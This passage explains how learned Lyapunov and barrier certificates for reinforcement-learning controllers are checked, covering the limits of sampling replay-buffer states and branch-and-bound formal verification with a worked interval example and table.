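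Replay-buffer states make a poor grid because they cluster where earlier policies spent their time, and the largest gap between them limits what a check on them can guarantee. Each stored next state resulted from a stored action, so a direct check must also cover actions, which adds dimensions.

The data cannot guarantee a value for K_f either. The steepest change between any two stored transitions is only a lower bound on K_f, because the dynamics could be steeper between samples. A designer must therefore know an upper bound from physics or assume one. The certificate may also not be smooth enough. *NLBAC*'s exact H jumps at the edge of the safe set, so no finite K bounds its rate of change there.

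Kushwaha and Biron describe almost-Lyapunov conditions, under which a system can remain stable even if V fails to decrease in some regions, as long as each connected region is small enough. A low overall share of violations does not show that each region is small. In a square with sides of 1, violations covering 1 percent of the area could form 10,000 separate squares with sides of 0.001 or a single square with sides of 0.1. The system could get trapped in the single larger square.

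### Verifying a certificate after training

Formal verification uses equations instead of samples to check an entire region. A common method, branch and bound, bounds the next state for a box of starting states. If the bounds satisfy the condition, the box passes. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the check on the smaller boxes.

Suppose a verifier checks the interval from x = 0.8 to x = 1 under the policy u = −x. The action lies between −1 and −0.8. Ignoring the dependence of u on x, the verifier finds that x' is at most 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, so h(x') is at least 0.08. The condition could require h(x') to be as large as 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the result is inconclusive.

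Splitting the interval in half resolves this:

| Starting states | Smallest possible h(x') | Largest required value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Both halves pass, which proves the condition for every state between 0.8 and 1. Verifiers for neural networks apply similar limits layer by layer. If a verifier finds a state that actually violates the condition, the learner can add it to the training data, retrain the certificate and check again. A failed check without a counterexample may mean only that the limits are too loose.

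The calculation uses the coefficient 0.1 from the equation of motion, but it does not need the exact value. If the designer knows only that the coefficient lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the left half still passes, and the right half passes after one more split. A verifier can therefore use an approximate model if it has a reliable bound on the model's error.

This is the main obstacle for a learner that has only stored transitions. Verifying a certificate against a learned model proves the condition only for that model. To extend the proof to the real system, the verifier must add the safety margin for prediction errors described earlier, based on an error bound that holds throughout the region for every action the policy takes there. A Gaussian process can provide such bounds with high probability, but they depend on assumptions about how smooth the unknown dynamics are and how much noise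 the data contain.

Some methods do not need the model, but they also do not check the whole region. Kushwaha and Biron describe a critic by Chang and colleagues that trains on clipped violations of the Lyapunov conditions and estimates the rate of change of V from consecutive states. Training therefore does not require equations, but the result is again an average over samples.

BLAC's policy also chooses actions at random and can draw them from anywhere in the allowed range. If even a small interval of those actions would violate the barrier condition, no verifier can prove that the policy satisfies it at every step. The designer can verify a deterministic version that always takes the central action, but must then use that version on the real system.

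Kushwaha and Biron say it is an open problem whether learned Lyapunov certificates remain valid under approximation and distribution shift. They also identify high-dimensional systems and incomplete observations as the main barriers to wider use. Incomplete observations make verification more work because the verifier must check every state consistent with the sensor readings.
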